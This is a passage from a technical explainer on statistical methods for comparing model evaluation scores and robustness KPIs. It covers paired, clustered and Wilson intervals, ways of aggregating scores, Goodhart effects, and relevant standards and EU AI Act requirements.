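A 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the two models had answered separate random samples, the standard error would be

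SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two accuracies. But A and B answered the same items. For that case, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each item, dᵢ. It is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. With d̄ as the average difference, the paired standard error is

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ].

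| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4.7 points | −0.3 to 18.3 points |
| Paired | 3.9 points | 1.4 to 16.6 points |

Only the second interval excludes zero. The paired interval is narrower because items that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. If the sample contains many hard items, both scores fall and the gap between them changes less. The independent-samples formula doesn't account for this, so it overstates the uncertainty.

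A simpler check uses only the 62 items on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 22 would happen about 3% of the time.

This is moderate evidence that A is better, and the size of its lead remains very uncertain. Even if the true gap is 9 points, a new test with 200 items would have only about a 64% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed:

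n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ².

Here δ is the gap to detect, and the constants correspond to a 95% interval and an 80% chance of detection. At the rate A and B disagree, detecting a 9-point gap takes about 300 items and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,700.

### Items that come in groups

Both intervals depend on the items being independent. This is doubtful, because a model that handles one advert for fireworks will probably handle the next. If the 200 items came from 20 categories of ten, and the differences within a category had a correlation of only 0.05, the paired interval would widen to between −0.2 and 18.2 points, and A's lead would no longer be statistically significant.

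Clustered standard errors account for this. For each category c, the analyst adds up dᵢ − d̄ over its items to get a total, D_c. Then

SE = √(Σ D_c²) / n.

If A's lead comes mostly from a few categories, the deviations in those categories add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, where each mathematics problem appears in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

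*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models tested on the same items. It handles groups of items with a mixed-effects model, which gives each group its own random shift in difficulty and estimates how much those shifts vary. This assumes the items are equally alike in every group. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others don't, the result can differ from Miller's, so comparing the two is a useful check.

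The analyst should allow for the choice of items if the claim extends beyond the items in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST of its 2026 report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and its interval is wider because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. The difference between two models can therefore be significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalised accuracy. The KPI for site Y concerns generalised accuracy, since the site will send new items every month.

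### Small tests

The intervals above assume that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal curve, as the central limit theorem implies. This approximation is poor for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often.

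If a model gets all 20 items in a test right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Taking that interval at face value is the same mistake as treating zero failures as proof of safety. With 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For a measured accuracy p on n items, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

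[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 right out of 20, and from 65% to 82% for B's 74 right out of 100 in the original site Y results. The site Y specification uses this interval.

Miller's paper relies on the central limit theorem throughout, and Bowyer and colleagues accept this for tests with thousands of items. Their objection matters most for specialised tests with tens of items and for slices of larger tests. They also found clustered standard errors unreliable when data were scarce. An analyst with only four withheld categories therefore needs more categories, because a better formula won't make the comparison reliable.

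### Repeated runs

Models that generate text partly at random add another source of noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Running each item several times and averaging its scores reduces this noise. If testers collect K answers per item, the variance of the measured accuracy is

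(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance between items in their chance of a correct answer, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same item. More answers reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per item then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. As with rewordings, ten answers to each of 200 items don't count as 2,000 independent results.

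Repeated runs improve precision more on some tests than on others. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One set was about simple tables, and the other was about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered a given table question more consistently than a given logic question, so extra runs would improve precision more on the logic questions.

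Miller advises against turning off the randomness just to steady the scores, even though it seems to need less computation. It changes the model's behaviour, so the KPI would no longer describe what customers get. It may not improve precision either. In the example with evenly spread chances, the model would always give the answer it previously gave most often to each true-or-false question. The variance would then be as high as with one random answer per item, and repeats couldn't reduce it.

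### The full profile of A and B

Here are the four accuracies, with 95% margins for each:

| Accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% ± 1.5 | 91% ± 1.8 |
| Worst-case, at one ε | 42% ± 3.1 | 56% ± 3.1 |
| On data from a new source | 82% ± 2.4 | 80% ± 2.5 |
| On unseen categories | 70% ± 6.4 | 61% ± 6.8 |
| Average | 72% | 72% |

The averages are equal because A's three leads of 3, 2 and 9 points add up to B's single lead of 14. A buyer who saw only the averages would think the models were interchangeable.

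Adding a score for reworded questions breaks the tie, but the winner depends on which score the developer adds. With mean accuracy over rewordings (90% for A and 89% for B), A leads 75.6% to 75.4%. With the share of items answered correctly on all 20 rewordings (68% and 80%), B leads 73.6% to 71.2%. An unweighted average is reasonable for quickly screening many models on similar tests, such as several kinds of blur. It is a poor way to choose between A and B, because it weights attacks and unseen categories equally without a reason.

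Before combining scores, the developer can discard any model that another *Pareto-dominates*. One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022, *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*). Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how much each measure matters.

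### Minimum thresholds

A developer can set a minimum for each measure. Model A fails if worst-case accuracy must be at least 50%, and model B fails if accuracy on unseen categories must be at least 65%. A developer who sets both minimums can use neither model.

This method suits decisions about whether a model is acceptable, especially when strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a fraud detector's high clean accuracy doesn't help a bank if criminals can easily evade the detector. If several models pass, the developer can choose the one that scores best on the most important measure.

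A minimum can make one model pass and another fail over a trivial difference. A's 70% on unseen categories passes a 65% minimum if the rule uses the measured figure, but fails if it uses the lower end of the Wilson interval, which is 63%. Measured worst-case accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so a model that passes could still fail under a better attack.

### Weighted scores

Weights let a strong result on one measure compensate for a weak one on another. If worst-case accuracy gets a weight of w and the other three measures share the rest equally, B wins whenever w is above one quarter. That threshold is exactly the equal weight, so a developer could make either model win with a tiny adjustment. Karl and colleagues note that it is hard to choose sensible weights before seeing the available trade-offs. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to favour a preferred model.

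A weighted sum can also overlook a balanced model. A third candidate might have 47% worst-case accuracy and 64% accuracy on unseen categories. Neither A nor B dominates it, but for every choice of weights, at least one of them has a higher weighted sum. If the models must instead reach at least 45% worst-case accuracy and 63% on unseen categories, only the third candidate passes.

Risk gives the weights a meaning. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, propose "key risk indicators", each of which is the average damage a model causes in one kind of situation. The total risk is

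Σ αᵢ ρᵢ

where ρᵢ is the indicator for situation i and αᵢ is the weight of that situation, such as how often it occurs. In an invented forecast for A and B, an error on an attacked item does ten times as much damage as any other error:

| Situation | Items per 1,000 | Damage per error | A's expected damage | B's expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items | 700 | 1 | 42 | 63 |
| New source | 200 | 1 | 36 | 40 |
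| Unseen categories | 80 | 1 | 24 | 31 |
| Attacked items | 20 | 10 | 116 | 88 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 218 | 222 |

A is slightly ahead. B would be ahead if an error under attack did more than about 11.5 times as much damage as an ordinary one. This method suits a developer choosing a model for a particular use, if someone can estimate the frequencies and the damage. When the ranking depends on a guess, as it does here, the developer should report the guessed value at which the ranking changes.

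Attack frequencies are especially hard to forecast, because attackers send more attacks when the attacks work. If the number of attacked items doubled to 40 per 1,000, with the additional ones replacing familiar items, B's expected damage would be 308 and A's 333.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tested their method on 20 image classifiers with simulated sensor faults, random noise, weather and attacks. They measured damage as the probability that the predicted class changed, and averaged all the indicators for the final score. One training loss made models much more robust to attacks but about equally robust to the other disturbances. This difference is visible in the separate indicators, but the final average would have shown only a general improvement. The team used standard attacks and did not adapt them to that loss, so a stronger attack might reduce the gain.

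### Reporting the scores separately

An unaggregated profile lets readers decide how much weight to give each KPI. It suits published results, because an outside buyer may face risks the developer never considered. It also suits developers who want to improve a model, since an average doesn't show what to fix. Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, supports this approach. It describes existing methods as "partial indicators" that assess robustness only in combination.

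The drawback of a profile is that it doesn't determine which model to choose, and a reader can pick out whichever row supports a choice already made. A developer can avoid this by publishing the whole profile and setting a separate decision rule before the test.

### When developers tune models to the KPI

A KPI represents something broader than the test itself. Site Y accuracy, for example, might stand for a model's ability to cope with new sites in general. Once developers train models to improve the KPI, the score can rise without any change in that ability, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

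It can happen without any training on the test items. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model at site Y, each with a true accuracy of exactly 65%. Each version has about a 2% chance of getting the required 144 items right. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would pass is 37%. Versions tested on the same items tend to succeed and fail together, so the actual chance would be lower, but the best score would still be inflated. Karl and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare versions on one part of the data and save another part for the final assessment.

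Another problem is that a test can overstate a model's robustness if developers trained the model on the tested disturbance. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees, which may handle those rotations well and still fail at 45 degrees.

If training on site Y's own data raised B's accuracy there from 74% to 86%, customers at that site would still benefit. To check whether the gain extends to other sites, a developer can track a related measure that nobody uses for tuning, such as accuracy at a third site. If the KPI rises and the related measure doesn't, the improvement is probably specific to the test. It also helps to keep test items hidden and replace old ones regularly, which is why the specification needs a date.

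### What standards and the law require

The guideline by Poretschkin and colleagues is a catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, for developers and auditors. It first appeared in German in 2021. For robustness, it requires a developer to:

1. list the disturbances the system may meet, with their likely frequency, strength and damage;
2. state how strong each disturbance can be before the system no longer has to process the input correctly;
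3. choose metrics and set a justified target interval for each type of disturbance;
4. test the model alone and as part of the finished application, and document any target it misses.

Beyond the limit in step 2, the system should detect the problem and respond safely, for example by handing control to a person. The catalogue contains no universal pass mark.

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series also leaves the targets to the tester. Its workflow starts with goals and metrics, continues with a written test plan, and returns to an earlier step if the model misses its objectives. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proofs.

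Part 3 covers statistical methods and is the most relevant to KPIs. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) is a draft of Part 3, dated 8 December 2025. The two bodies circulated it for comment and warned that it could change before becoming an international standard. The draft requires testers to set and justify thresholds before the assessment, and to test disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. Once a system is in use, its operator must keep checking it against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high.

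Under one of the draft's rules, a system is robust if its performance drops by less than a set threshold when conditions change from expected to unexpected. If the threshold for data from the new source were 11.5 points, B would pass with a drop of 11 points and A would fail with a drop of 12, even though A is more accurate on that data. Like other scores based on performance drops, this rule needs a minimum performance requirement as well.

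In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* proposes voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. The draft was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They must make systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect them against attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs.

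These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

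Article 15 does not set numerical thresholds. If A and B were high-risk systems, their worst-case accuracies of 42% and 56% would not be enough to determine whether either complied. The developer would have to justify the chosen level based on the system's purpose and what current methods can achieve.
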